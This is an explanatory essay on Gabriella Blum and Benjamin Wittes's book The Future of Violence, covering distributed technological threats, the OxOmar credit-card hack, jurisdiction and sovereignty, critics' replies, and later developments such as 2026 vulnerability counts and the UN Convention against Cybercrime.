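# Gabriella Blum on sovereignty and the international governance of distributed technological threats

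## What threat do Blum and Wittes describe?

Gabriella Blum is a professor of human rights and humanitarian law at Harvard Law School. Benjamin Wittes is a senior fellow at the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and editor-in-chief of Lawfare, a website on national security law. In March 2015 they published *The Future of Violence*, a book about how security changes when technology gives individuals and small groups powers of attack that once belonged to governments. In a Lawfare post of the same title announcing the book, they asked how to govern a world where "anyone can attack anyone from anywhere".

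At the launch event (transcript published by the Brookings Institution as *Confronting National Security Threats in the Technology Age*, 2015), Wittes recalled that he was teaching himself about cybersecurity when someone asked him for a paper on biosecurity, a subject he hardly knew. He found specialists in both fields having the same debate, each as though the other field did not exist. Both worried that ever more people could do devastating harm without a state's backing, and that the harm crossed borders. Both also faced an "attribution problem", because nobody could be sure who had carried out an attack. Wittes expected to finish with a "laundry list of policy prescriptions", the usual Brookings product. Then Blum, the international lawyer of the two, started asking where a state's jurisdiction comes from, which Wittes said he had never given much thought. The more such questions they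 asked each other, the fewer policy questions they felt able to answer, and the book became a work of political and legal theory.

### The state's side of the bargain

The theory starts from the social contract, an old idea in political philosophy about why a government may command people. People give up some of their freedom, above all the freedom to use force on one another, to a common authority that protects them in return. The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes, writing in 1651, called that authority the Leviathan, after a sea monster in the Bible. Blum described the bargain similarly at the launch, saying that citizens give up power, the state gets a monopoly on force, and the state protects them from each other and from faraway enemies. Wittes added that this promise of safety comes almost before civil liberties, so a state that can no longer keep it has a fundamental problem.

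Westphalian sovereignty is the principle that each state has near-exclusive authority inside its borders and very little outside them. It is named after the Peace of Westphalia, the 1648 treaties that ended the Thirty Years' War. Jurisdiction is a state's legal power to make rules, judge conduct under them and enforce them. Borders limit enforcement most strictly. A parliament can pass a law about what foreigners do abroad, and a court at home may hear the case, but the police cannot arrest someone in another country without that country's permission.

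### From spiders to many-to-many threats

Blum worked out much of the argument alone three years before the book, though as part of the same project with Wittes. Blum (2012), in *Invisible Threats*, an essay for the Hoover Institution at Stanford, used a lethal, insect-sized robot as her running example. Wittes (2012), in *Gabriella Blum on Spiders and "Invisible Threats"*, quoted the opening at length. In it, someone steps into the shower and finds a spider. The spider may be real, or it may be a $49.95 camera drone that belongs to a neighbor with a grudge about the dog. It may also be a robot that a business rival has sent to kill. In that case, it draws blood, checks the DNA against a commercial database, injects an undetectable poison, leaves under the bedroom door and self-destructs, while its owner is on vacation in Provence.

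The story illustrates three features of new weapons that, in Blum's view, make violence more likely: proliferation, remoteness and concealment. Weapons proliferate as they become small, cheap and easy to use. Remoteness lets an attacker in Provence strike without getting past a border guard or a locked front door. Concealment gives attackers less reason to hold back, because they don't expect to be caught. Blum called a weapon with all three features "perfect", and thought such weapons would make individuals, groups and states more equal in power. She also thought they would blur the categories the law uses to sort violence, such as war and crime, or citizen and alien. She concluded that sovereignty would need rethinking, with some move toward global policing.

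Some of this proliferation was already real in 2012. Blum pointed to drones the size of a cereal box that cost about $300 and that an untrained person could fly with an iPhone, and to Cornell scientists who had 3-D-printed the wing parts of a hand-sized drone. She gave 2030 as an uncertain estimate for working insect-sized drones like the spider, and noted that engineers still struggled to keep tiny drones in the air for long with anything useful on board. But her argument applies to any weapon that is cheap, works from far away and hides its user, and malicious software already fits that description fairly well.

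The joint book makes that generalization, covering networked computers, biotechnology, robotics, hybrids of the three, and technologies nobody has thought of yet. Wittes argued in 2015 that the power to attack is becoming universal and that distance no longer limits its use, so no single state can fully protect its own people. He and Blum call the result a world of "many-to-many threats and defenses", in which every person, group, company or state can threaten every other and has to fear every other. Wittes said they were not claiming that anyone quite lived in such a world yet, only that it was approaching fast.

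Blum gave rough numbers for the change at the Brookings Institution. A state looking abroad for enemies used to have to consider the other 192 members of the United Nations. Now it also has to consider hundreds of thousands of companies and organizations, and seven billion people. She called this "a very extreme view", and it is, because it counts everyone who might conceivably pose a threat, including the great majority who never will.

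Blum also cautioned that technology empowers states too, and that the state may still turn out to be the biggest winner of the technological revolution. She described it as an open question who gains more from the arms race and who ends up more exposed. In the launch post, by contrast, she and Wittes ask whether the Leviathan will end up "toothless in a sea of super-empowered smaller fishes". Together, the caveat and the post suggest a narrower claim than the slogan about anyone attacking anyone. States may grow stronger in absolute terms and still fail to protect each citizen from every stranger.

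### One fact changed

The book opens with three real events and changes one fact in each. In one, someone blows up the Deepwater Horizon oil rig on purpose. In another, the person behind the 2001 anthrax letters, who actually labeled the envelopes and told recipients to take penicillin, tries to kill as many people as possible. The third case involves borders.

Luis Mijangos, a hacker in Southern California, infected the devices of women and girls with malicious software, secretly took nude pictures of them through their own webcams, and used the pictures to extort sexual videos. The FBI estimated that he had more than 200 victims, about half of them minors. A court sent him to prison for several years.

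Wittes said only that "all sorts of jurisdictional questions" would follow if Mijangos lived abroad, in one of the places that scam emails come from, but the definitions above show what they are. Mijangos never had to be near his victims, so he could hurt the same people with the same software. The FBI would find it much harder to act against him. American law may well cover what he did, and an American court might be willing to try him, but agents could not search his home or arrest him without the help of the government where he lived. That government might be unable to help, or uninterested because none of the victims were its citizens. The book also describes a real attack of this sort, by a hacker who used the name OxOmar, in which at least three countries had some claim to act.

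Unlike the spider, this example requires no new invention, and it does not involve mass death. A competent police force solved this ordinary, ugly crime, but might not have if the criminal had lived somewhere else. It is probably the strongest of the three examples as evidence for the claim about borders.

### Why is there not more of it already?

Ben Wizner, a lawyer who directed the American Civil Liberties Union's project on speech, privacy and technology, liked the book but asked at its launch why the world is not already far more violent if so many people can do so much harm. The means of mass killing are old. Wizner recalled that educated members of a Japanese cult killed a dozen people by releasing sarin, a nerve gas, in the Tokyo subway, while attackers with knives killed about three times as many at a Chinese train station. In Rwanda, the killers favored machetes. He thought that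 most terrorists want some political result and that killing at random on a huge scale would not achieve it, so an account of the threat has to explain motives as well as means.

Wittes granted that the question becomes "more mysterious" the more one reads about what is technically possible. His first, tentative answer was that there may not be many people who want to end the world. Few of those have the scientific training, and the few who do are more likely than average to do something crazy that gets them arrested first. His second answer was that terrorists are unimaginative and copy what worked last time. Suicide bombing went from almost unknown to the tool of choice within a few years, after Hezbollah had some success with it in the 1980s and Hamas learned to organize it on a large scale in 1994 and 1995. After September 11, 2001, al-Qaeda kept coming back to airplanes.

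The first answer weakens the premise more than Wittes acknowledged. Suppose the number of dangerous people is the population, times the share who want mass death, times the share of those who are able to cause it. New technology raises the share who are able. If the share who want mass death is tiny, the total can stay small for a long time, and seven billion is the wrong number to worry about. But if a weapon can kill millions, even a few such people are a serious threat. The point about imitation is less reassuring still. It explains why nobody has tried the worst things, but it also implies that one success could have many imitators. Wizner remarked that in that case Blum and Wittes had done a disservice by publishing the book. Wittes said they had worried about that.

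Blum said that the old kinds of violence continue while new technology enables more people to do harm. Physical assault requires someone willing to get close to the victim, but a person who would never do that may be quite willing to hurt somebody by clicking on a computer. She wondered whether Mijangos, about whom she knew nothing personally, would have dared to stand outside women's windows with a camera. She offered this as a guess about psychology. It fits the kind of harm Mijangos did but has little to do with human extinction. She also observed that Hezbollah was trying out drones and that each round of fighting between Israel and Hamas brought more cyberattacks, though none had yet done much damage.

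Wizner also objected to the book's range. Cyberattacks cause harm, but nobody can plausibly say that they threaten human existence, while an engineered germ might. He feared that discussing the two together would produce the worst politics. When people consider the end of the species, fear takes over, and governments turn to the "One Percent Doctrine", the view he ascribed to a former vice president that a grave enough danger demands action even when it is very unlikely. He had the invasion of Iraq in mind. Blum agreed that the scenarios are very different, and said this was why she and Wittes had not let the worst one dominate the discussion. They wanted to focus on more mundane and more likely harms.

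That is a sensible way to order the debate, but Wittes had not quite kept to it. Minutes earlier, William Galston, a political theorist at Brookings, had suggested that the threat was less new than it seemed. Wittes replied that the possibility of individuals engineering microbes that nobody could treat was by itself different in kind from anything society had faced before. So the claim that the threat is new depends on the catastrophic case, while the claim that it is likely depends on the mundane ones, and a reader can accept either claim without the other.

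### Software flaws in 2026

The mundane side of the threat includes software vulnerabilities, which are mistakes in a program that an attacker can use to break in. Public registries give each newly reported one an identifier. *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025* (Loupia, 2026), a report on the French technology site Clubic, cites the security firm VulnCheck's count of more than 100,000 new vulnerabilities by mid-November 2026, over twice the figure for all of 2025. VulnCheck says researchers found most of them with the help of AI.

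Attackers exploit a steady 1.4 percent or so of recorded flaws, according to VulnCheck figures that Cornelißen (2026) reports in *100.000 CVEs*. The registries recorded 48,150 flaws in 2025, and 1.4 percent of that is about 670. VulnCheck had already listed 1,363 known exploited flaws for 2026, about twice as many, because the total number of flaws doubled while the exploited share stayed the same.

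Other counts show a smaller rise. Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, reported an analysis by Cisco's security researchers in which additions to the US government's list of exploited flaws rose 37 percent from a year earlier, while published flaws rose 105 percent. That list lags because officials add a flaw only once they have evidence of an attack. Google, with a much narrower count, found 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, against 127 in the whole of 2025, according to Greig (2026), in *Google*. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of such data, does not divide exploited flaws by published ones, since the published total has grown partly because more organizations may now issue identifiers. "About twice as many" is therefore in the upper part of a range, though all these counts rose.

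None of them counts attackers or victims, either. Attackers can use one flaw against thousands of targets, and they may be a government's hackers. Hinton notes that attackers reuse the same working flaws against many organizations, and that more than a third of the flaws under active attack date from 2025 or earlier. This looks much like the habit Wittes saw in terrorists, who stick with methods that have worked before.

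The clearer sign of proliferation is how researchers now disclose software flaws. They used to give the software maker about 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. Some now publish immediately, reasoning that if one AI can find the flaw, any AI can. Attackers have also sped up. According to VulnCheck figures reported by Cornelißen, the median time from a flaw's publication to its first known use in an attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026.

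## Why do they think territorial sovereignty copes badly with it?

Wittes and Blum argue that in a world of many-to-many threats, borders no longer define how vulnerable a state is or how far its authority reaches. Their main example is the hacker OxOmar.

### The OxOmar case

Blum and Wittes tell the story in passages of their book reproduced on a University of Vienna course page. In December 2011 someone calling himself OxOmar got into tens of thousands of Israeli credit card accounts and published details of thousands of them. He described himself as a Saudi and "one of the strongest haters of Israel". A month later he and his friends in a group called Group-XP hacked the Israeli stock exchange and the airline El Al, without affecting trading or flights. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Saudi hackers claim they published Israeli credit card numbers* (2012), the hackers claimed to have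 published data on nearly half a million Israelis, while the Bank of Israel put the number of cards at about 15,000.

Nobody has publicly established who OxOmar was or where he operated from. Lappin reported in *Credit card hacker denies Israeli blogger unmasked him* that a blogger spent eight hours on the question and named a 19-year-old living in Mexico, with origins in the United Arab Emirates. OxOmar denied it. Israel Hayom reported in *Where in the world is Omar the hacker?* that other investigators analyzed internet traffic and identified six possible hackers in various countries, including one in Croatia and one in Mexico. Blum and Wittes therefore assume, for the sake of argument, that he was a Saudi citizen who acted from Mexico.

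On that assumption, three countries have a claim to jurisdiction, each on a different ground. Mexico can rely on territory, because a state may punish anyone for what they do on its soil. Saudi Arabia can rely on nationality, because a state may hold its citizens to its laws even when they are abroad. Israel can rely on the harm, because many states claim a power to punish foreigners for acts abroad that injure their citizens or have serious effects at home. Blum discussed the same three countries at the Brookings Institution and said that international law has no concrete answer. All three have jurisdiction in some ways, to varying degrees, and so in some ways none of them does.

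This follows from the difference between making law and enforcing it. All three countries may outlaw what OxOmar did, and their laws can overlap without much trouble, but only Mexico may send police to arrest him. Israel has the strongest reason to pursue him, but it can only ask Mexico to prosecute him or extradite him for trial, and Mexico can refuse. Saudi Arabia had little reason to help Israel, since the two countries had no diplomatic relations in 2012. The case therefore depends on whether Mexico is willing to take the trouble when none of the victims are Mexican.

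The same affair was easier to police inside Israel. Lappin and Lidman reported in *'Israeli contacted Arab hacker, used credit cards'* that police in Jerusalem had arrested a 15-year-old on suspicion of using the leaked card numbers to buy computer equipment and book holidays. He had received an email from OxOmar. Israeli law may well have covered both the boy and OxOmar, but only the boy lived where Israeli police could arrest him.

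The example is fair, but its central assumption removes the biggest obstacle. If Israel had known that the culprit was in Mexico, it could at least have asked Mexico for help. With six suspects in several countries, it hardly knew whom to ask. Sovereignty makes this worse, because investigators often need foreign governments or companies to hand over records. But an anonymous attacker would be a problem even if the world had a single police force.

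### Five pairs of categories

Blum and Wittes trace these difficulties to a habit of sorting security questions into pairs of opposites, which they take from the legal scholar Philip Bobbitt and call "antinomies". The University of Vienna excerpts contain five. An act is public if an official does it, and private if an individual or a firm does. It is territorial if it happens inside a state's borders, and otherwise extraterritorial. The person who does it is a citizen or an alien. The law that applies is domestic, made by a legislature, or international, based on a treaty or a binding custom. A violent act is either a crime or an act of war. Together, these classifications determine what a government may do alone and what it may do only with another state's consent.

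If OxOmar had worked for Saudi intelligence, his attack would have been a public act, and Israel could have held Saudi Arabia responsible for it. As far as anyone knows, he was a private person, so neither Saudi Arabia nor Mexico has to answer for the attack, except perhaps for failing to stop him. This distinction between public and private acts made more sense when private persons could do only local damage. It is also hard to apply when outsiders can't tell whether a government is backing a hacker.

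Whether the attack was territorial depends on which part of it one counts. OxOmar was in Mexico, the cardholders were in Israel, and the servers might have been in another country. Blum and Wittes ask whether the servers' location should matter. If it did, a company that chose a data center site for its cheap electricity would also unintentionally determine which country could prosecute its attackers.

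States use citizenship to decide whom they may regulate abroad and whom they owe protection. In this case it gives Saudi Arabia a claim, although that country has the least connection to the crime. Citizenship is also a poor guide to danger here, since the suspect in Jerusalem was an Israeli using other Israelis' cards. Blum thinks the distinction between citizens and foreigners is also weakening as a limit on what governments owe foreigners. She told the audience at Brookings that the United States could not keep treating the privacy of Germans or Argentinians as none of its concern.

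The choice between domestic and international law is no easier. Domestic criminal law applies to individuals, but each country has its own laws, procedures and sentences, so OxOmar would face three different codes. The international rules on the use of force are common to all three countries, but they mainly address states and organized armed groups, so they don't fit a hacker with a few friends well.

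The choice between crime and war matters most, because it determines how much force a government may use. Criminal law forbids nearly all violence between private persons, and the police may use force only under strict conditions. Under the laws of war, combatants may shoot at each other without further justification, and a state may not prosecute a captured soldier merely for having fought. Blum and Wittes ask whether Israel, if it tracked OxOmar down in Mexico, could arrest him, kill him, or only ask for his extradition. The Mexican police would be responsible for dealing with him if he is a criminal, but Israel might be allowed to target him if he is a belligerent.

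The hack involved stolen card numbers and hurt nobody, but Danny Ayalon, Israel's deputy foreign minister, described it in terms close to war. He called it a "breach of sovereignty comparable to a terrorist operation", according to eWeek's *Israel Likens Credit Card Breach to Terrorist Act* (2012). The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported his warning that hackers would have no immunity from Israeli reprisals. He also praised the United States for declaring that it would respond to attacks in its cyberspace as it would to a missile attack.

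Blum and Wittes list several features that make terrorism look more like crime or more like war, and OxOmar's case has some of each. It resembles war in that he claimed a political motive, belonged to a group, struck from abroad and chose his victims by nationality. But he killed nobody, and his group, Group-XP, did not resemble an army. On balance he looks like a criminal with a political grudge. Terrorism that kills people is harder to classify. When Major Nidal Hasan shot thirteen people dead at Fort Hood, a US Army base, in 2009, many politicians and journalists called it terrorism, while the Department of Defense called it the "criminal act of a single individual". Most European governments treat terrorism as crime. The United States and Israel, which have faced more of it from abroad, treat it partly as war.

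To some extent, then, governments choose whether to treat an attack as crime or war. Bobbitt (2006), in *Waging War Against Terror*, held that the attacks of September 11, 2001 were "infamous crimes", and that the war against terror began only when the United States decided to treat them as acts of war. Stigall (2013), a lawyer at the US Justice Department, explained in *Ungoverned Spaces, Transnational Crime, and the Prohibition on Extraterritorial Enforcement Jurisdiction* that international law allows police to do very little on foreign soil, but in certain circumstances gives the military wide latitude, including to kill. Stigall argued that military force may often be the only lawful option for dealing with criminals abroad. Governments can therefore be tempted to treat a crime as an act of war, since this might give them a legal argument for using force in a country where they may not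 send police.

Scholars doubted the distinction between crime and war before 2015. After the September 11 attacks, Feldman (2002) wrote in *Choices of Law, Choices of War* that it needed serious rethinking, and he expected the United States to settle on some complicated combination of the two. Blum broadened the criticism in her 2012 essay, and the joint book extends it to all five pairs. The book attributes the problem to technology, but also to the growth of cross-border activity, the rise of powerful nonstate groups, and human rights law, which limits how states treat people. Most crime is still local, and the old categories work well for a neighborhood burglary, but they fail for the cases the book covers.

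### What the system needs from states

Blum said at the Brookings Institution that the Westphalian system is a good idea if the state is the lasting unit that holds the most power and if each state can police its own territory. She seems to have doubts mainly about the policing.

Territorial sovereignty forbids Israel to send police to Mexico, which is tolerable as long as Mexico deals with people who attack Israelis from there. If a government has lost control of its territory, nobody can lawfully deal with such attackers. Blum noted that the Fund for Peace and other Washington think tanks list dozens of countries as very fragile. She called the future of the state's ability to govern its own territory "maybe the greatest security challenge of our time". When attackers can strike from a distance, weak government in one country becomes a security problem for all the others.

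The OxOmar case supports this only in part. Mexico had a functioning national government, and Israel would have needed its cooperation more than its strength. Stigall writes of places where no government is "willing or able" to act, which describes the gap better than ability alone. Willingness may matter more for hacking than for piracy, because a hacker needs electricity and a good connection, which are easiest to find in working states. A strong state that chooses to shelter hackers may also be harder to deal with than a weak one that would welcome help.

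### Galston's reply

William Galston agreed with Blum and Wittes that a state which cannot protect its people is in serious trouble, but he doubted that technology would bring states to that point. He compared the process to an arms race, in which insurgents may get the first advantage from a new technology, but functioning states usually catch up and the balance of power returns to about where it started. He cited Egypt, where protesters had used Facebook in the Tahrir Square uprising, but four years later the old order was back, "more entrenched than ever". He also said that the internet had perplexed China's rulers ten years earlier, but that they now controlled it quite effectively.

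In these examples, the governments of Egypt and China regained control over their own citizens at home, where they have all the police they need. Blum raised the slightly different problem of protecting people from strangers abroad. The arms-race model also leaves out the harm that people suffer before the state catches up, which may be bearable with most crime but might not be with an engineered disease.

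Galston also argued that these challenges to the state system were not new. He said no state has ever had a complete monopoly on legitimate force, because people keep a right to defend themselves when the state cannot or will not do it. People had also said a hundred years earlier that technology was fundamentally changing the state, yet a recognizable descendant of the Westphalian system was still there, and he predicted there would be another in a hundred years. Even the Islamic State, the jihadist group that then held parts of Iraq and Syria, wanted territory and a tax code, which Galston took as a criticism of al-Qaeda, which had neither. Galston answered Wittes's point about engineered microbes by saying that nuclear weapons could end the species too. Wittes and Blum replied that only a handful of states had them.

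The historical record mostly supports Galston. Stuster (2017), in *The State of Sovereignty*, reviewed three recent books that all found sovereignty in crisis. He observed that the Westphalian framework had persisted, with revisions, after the Napoleonic Wars and the First World War, and that predictions of crisis often look wrong in hindsight. Bobbitt (2008), in *Terror and Consent*, took a position between Galston's and Blum's. He thought that states survive by changing form, and that the nation-state was giving way to a more decentralized "market-state". But he also said that for five centuries only a state could destroy another state, and that this would not remain true much longer. The Westphalian system's survival also doesn't show that it copes well with threats, since it outlived both world wars without preventing either.

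Galston's most pointed remark was that the book has "a kind of a split personality". On page 9, Blum and Wittes write that new technology has weakened states relative to their citizens, but about 250 pages later they conclude that "the leviathan is still the best friend we've got".

Kathryn Urban, in American University's *Book Review*, reads Blum and Wittes's book as arguing that the state protects people less well than it used to, but that nobody else would do it better. In her account, they regard states as the only actors able to disrupt and deter attacks, and the only ones with a reason to cooperate across borders. Cameron Pringle, an Air Force officer who reviewed the book for a military journal, noted that the same technologies may produce super-empowered states as well as super-empowered individuals, though he still took the book to show power shifting toward the individual.

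The claim on page 9 that states have lost power to their citizens is premature if, as Blum said at the launch, states may yet turn out to be the biggest winners. But she and Wittes need only the weaker claim that states are necessary and that no state can protect its people alone. The argument about jurisdiction supports this whether states or individuals end up with more power. Israel was far more powerful than OxOmar, but it still could not lawfully arrest him in Mexico.

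### Drones and territory since 2025

Two drone attacks in June 2025 are relevant to the dispute. Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia in cargo trucks and struck aircraft as far away as Siberia. It had used AI to train the drones to recognize Russian bombers, working from photographs of a retired one in a museum. Less than two weeks later Israel launched swarms of explosive drones from inside Iran and knocked out radar and missile sites just before its bombers attacked.

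In *A Shakeup Is Coming for the Nation-State*, a spring 2026 essay in The New Atlantis, Stephen Sims concludes that a large territory no longer protects what lies deep inside it. He expects small groups with cheap drones to destabilize fragile states until large regions have a government in name only. Richer and better organized states would adapt by tracking everyone within their borders and using AI to detect threats before anyone acts. Sims calls the result an "AI Leviathan" and fears what it would do to freedom.

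If this is right, Galston and Blum are right about different countries. Strong states catch up but greatly reduce liberty, while weak ones lose control of more places from which people can attack other countries. But Sims presents this as a thought experiment and allows that none of it may happen. Governments carried out both attacks he uses as his main examples, and Israel's relied on vast amounts of intelligence. The attacks are good evidence that borders and distance protect a country less than they did, but much weaker evidence that a small private group could carry out similar ones.

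## What should states do across borders?

Blum expects powerful states to act alone across borders much more often, and a growing number of countries to do the same, whatever anyone advises. At the Brookings Institution, she listed the forms this already took in 2015. American laws against material support for terrorism applied to people anywhere in the world. Governments spied on other countries' citizens, sometimes aggressively. Occasionally they abducted suspects abroad to try them at home, and at the extreme they carried out targeted killings or larger bombing campaigns.

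Blum recommended that states cooperate much more to complement what they do alone, partly to prevent a "Wild West" and partly because it would work better. She did not ask governments to give up unilateralism, meaning action by one state without the agreement of the others concerned. She expected both unilateralism and multilateralism, which is action under shared rules or institutions, to grow.

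### How one country's law reaches foreigners

Blum's clearest example of unilateral law, the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977, involves no violence. It forbids American companies to bribe foreign officials. Those companies could object that their French competitors paid bribes and even deducted them from their taxes. The United States therefore wanted to bind foreign companies too, to protect its own firms as well as to curb bribery. The law now requires only a slight connection to the country. Blum said a foreign company is "on the hook" if a check happens to clear through an American bank or a phone call passes through the United States. She expects more laws like this.

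The later history of the bribery law supports her hope for cooperation, because a rule that the United States had adopted alone became a shared one after twenty years. In 1997 France, the other members of the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) and a few other states signed a convention that requires each of them to make bribing foreign officials a crime. Congress extended the American law to more foreigners in 1998, when it put the convention into effect.

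The same commercial pressure could help with some of the threats in the book. If a country makes its DNA synthesis companies check their customers, the companies' costs rise, so the country has a reason to want foreign competitors to do the same. But a law against hacking doesn't put a country's companies at a disadvantage, so they have no similar reason to lobby for such laws abroad.

Laws that reach abroad may also encourage other states to pass their own. Wittes pointed out that 193 governments each have some claim over the same conduct online, which raises the question of whether the strongest simply set the rules. Wizner suggested that the countries with the most to protect should be the most interested in having rules. He recalled the director of the National Security Agency, the US electronic spying agency, saying that companies could build lawful government access into encrypted products,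 and Yahoo asking what to do when China came with a warrant.

### What cooperation would cost

Sharing intelligence and planning strategy together would limit a state's sovereignty less than any of Blum's other proposals. A government that passes on a tip may expose a source, but it still decides whom to arrest on its own territory.

Joint policing is a much larger concession for states. Blum wants them to give foreign forces jurisdiction on their territory where effective policing requires it. In OxOmar's case, Mexico would have to let Israeli police search and arrest people there.

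Some weak states already do something similar, which an essay for the Hoover Institution calls "contracting out" internal security. Several Latin American countries have let in teams of armed American advisers, some of which later took part in operations, and Yemeni leaders publicly endorsed American drones. International law allows this if the host agrees freely, but the host government may lose legitimacy at home. The essay predicts that a general UN convention approving such contracts "will never happen", because the G77 group of developing countries is committed to nonintervention. It suggests that willing states instead form a coalition with agreed principles.

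In all these examples, a stronger state operates inside a weaker one. Blum's reasoning would apply equally to Mexican police operating in Texas, since Americans can also attack Mexicans from a distance, but such an operation is much harder to imagine.

Blum has also raised the possibility of a multinational police force, according to a Harvard Law School article about the book. If such a force could make arrests, member states would no longer decide case by case whether to let foreign officers in. Urban criticizes Wittes and Blum for recommending more international policing without explaining how to get beyond bodies that are "limited" or that only do "liaison" (p. 242), such as Interpol. Interpol passes information and wanted notices between national police forces, and its staff do not arrest anyone.

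This gap is serious because going beyond liaison requires a state to let somebody else use force inside its borders. Perhaps every state would be safer if all of them did so, but that gives no state a reason to go first. Pringle similarly thought that Blum and Wittes put "undue faith" in international law and norms, though he agreed that shared vulnerability might lead states to reconsider their traditional claims to sovereignty.

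Blum also wants richer countries to help weak states govern themselves. She said that caring whether Somalia functions is now a matter of strategic self-interest as well as benevolence. Such help may give donors some influence over the recipient government. But if it works, it strengthens that government's sovereignty, because the aim is for the country to do its own policing.

Amy Zegart, who was not replying to Blum, argued in *Stop Drinking the Weak Sauce*, a Foreign Policy article, that Washington's fixation on weak states was distracting it from the real threats. A 2015 essay for the Hoover Institution makes the same case in detail, pointing out that the weakest states have not produced the most or the worst international terrorists. Two brothers born and raised in France attacked the magazine Charlie Hebdo in January 2015, and France ranked 160th of 178 countries on an index of state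 fragility. Terrorists cannot produce the material for a nuclear bomb in a remote hideout, and the most damaging cyberattacks also require the resources of a capable state, such as Russia or China.

This is a good argument against calling fragile states the greatest security challenge of the time, as Blum was inclined to do, but a weaker one against the proposal to help them. The Hoover essay ranks threats to vital American interests, and a hacker who extorts teenagers does not endanger those. The point about nuclear material also does not apply to malicious software, which needs no rare ingredient. Still, if the aim is to catch hackers, training police in a middle-income country with good internet connections may do more than spending the same money in Somalia.

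Blum's last proposal is that states take some account of foreigners' rights. She gave no rule for how much privacy the United States owes a German. This matters because she also favors surveillance. She told Harvard Law School that she was comfortable with it "within bounds" if it protected her from "Little Brothers", who are less accountable than a democratic government. But Germans cannot vote out American officials, so this accountability does little to protect them. Protecting them would probably require rules that a court could enforce, and those rules would limit the foreign surveillance that Blum expects to increase.

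Jim Harper of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, thought that Wittes and Blum were rethinking jurisdiction, sovereignty and international governance on the basis of an unproven premise. He wrote that most people are "nice", and that defenses follow closely behind new dangers. He would have preferred a study of specific technologies, though he accepted that an engineered disease might do extraordinary damage before defenses caught up. Harper didn't discuss the cross-border proposals individually. His objection applies most strongly to a multinational police force, which would be a very large change for a threat that may not arrive, and only weakly to sharing evidence about hackers, who are already a problem.

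### Private retaliation

Blum warned that people may retaliate across borders if their government cannot or will not act. After OxOmar's attack, Israeli hackers targeted Saudis who had nothing to do with him, choosing victims by nationality as he had. This reversed the jurisdictional problem, since these attackers were in Israel, where Saudi police could not reach them.

Wittes had relied on private protection himself. When someone attacked Lawfare's website, the attack was too small to interest the police, so he paid the web security company Cloudflare, which he compared to a bodyguard. Galston also saw a danger in this. In parts of Latin America, he said, rich people rely on private guards and care less and less about everyone else's security. This is a reasonable worry about inequality, but hiring protection of this kind does not involve attacking people in another country.

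### When may a state intervene by force?

All of Blum's proposals assume that the other government agrees. Galston considered cases where it doesn't, and argued that one state's sovereignty has always been limited by another's right to defend itself. His example was Chinese factories that pollute American air. Nobody thinks the United States would be justified in bombing them, but harm comes in degrees, and at some point a state may be justified in infringing the sovereignty of a neighbor that causes or tolerates it. Galston expected people to argue "for a very long time" about where that point lies.

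The United States and some other governments rely on the more specific doctrine that a state under attack from a nonstate group may use force against that group in another country, without that country's consent, if the government there is "unwilling or unable" to deal with the threat. American forces killed Osama bin Laden in Pakistan without Pakistan's approval. According to the first Hoover Institution essay, the United States has invoked some version of self-defense when acting alone.

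The main legal objection to the doctrine is based on the UN Charter, which forbids states to use force against each other unless the Security Council authorizes it or they are defending themselves against an armed attack. Critics read the second exception as covering only attacks for which a state is responsible. They object that a government that fails to catch a terrorist group has not attacked anyone, yet the doctrine would let another country bomb its territory. The International Court of Justice gave this reading some support in 2004, when it described self-defense as a right against an armed attack by another state. Supporters of the doctrine reply that the Charter does not specify who must have carried out the attack. Even if they are right, the country that wants to use force would also be the one judging whether the other state is unwilling or unable to stop the threat.

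*Defining Down Sovereignty* (2016), an essay published for the Carnegie Council for Ethics in International Affairs, tries to deal with that last difficulty. It proposes that states have a responsibility to prevent international terrorism, and that a state's failure to meet it, whether the state is unwilling or unable, can justify armed intervention. But it calls for the international community to settle how serious the failure must be and who decides. The essay presents this as a moral standard and does not try to turn it into law. It also cautions that the UN's "responsibility to protect", which concerns genocide and other mass atrocities, lost support after governments used it to justify the 2003 invasion of Iraq and the 2011 intervention in Libya.

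Neither Blum nor Wittes endorsed the "unwilling or unable" doctrine at the launch. Blum responded to Galston's remark about self-defense only by discussing vigilantes. She called targeted killing the most extreme form of unilateralism and predicted more of it, but did not recommend it. The doctrine also wouldn't help much with OxOmar, since hardly anyone would call the theft of credit card numbers an armed attack.

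Wizner worried that fear leads to overreaction, as he thought it had in Iraq. This worry is most serious when governments are deciding whether to use force. He said that after September 11 people admired the politicians who thought existing institutions could not cope and wanted secret prisons, while those who trusted the institutions looked naive. Blum's figures support him. She said Americans tolerate 13,000 to 17,000 homicides a year but are far more anxious about terrorism, which kills perhaps 10 to 20. If so, a government that has just suffered an attack is a poor judge of whether its neighbor has crossed Galston's threshold. Wizner praised the book's conclusion for warning that overreaction is as much to be feared as inaction.

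Another Hoover Institution essay cites the same fear in recommending that strong states help strengthen weak governments before a mass-casualty attack occurs. It predicts that after such an attack from ungoverned territory, strong states would strike without permission and bring back some form of colonial rule.

### The UN Convention against Cybercrime

Since 2015, governments have negotiated a treaty on some of the cooperation that Blum wanted. The Budapest Convention, a 2001 Council of Europe treaty on cybercrime, already existed, but China, India and Russia never joined it. Russia proposed a UN treaty as an alternative in 2017. The General Assembly adopted the UN Convention against Cybercrime on December 24, 2024, and countries began signing it in Hanoi on October 25, 2025, according to the UN Office on Drugs and Crime.

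The convention is not yet in force. Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, reported in early December that 96 countries had signed it but only three had ratified it. It needs 40 ratifications to take effect. The United States has not signed. After the Hanoi ceremony, the State Department told The Record, a cybersecurity news site, that it "continues to review the treaty".

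Countries that join the treaty must outlaw a list of offenses, including unauthorized access to computers and online fraud. They must also give their investigators powers to preserve, search and intercept data, and help each other through extradition and legal assistance (Propp and Kennedy-Mayo, *From Budapest to Hanoi*, 2025). The duty to share electronic evidence extends beyond hacking to any "serious crime", meaning one with a maximum sentence of at least four years.

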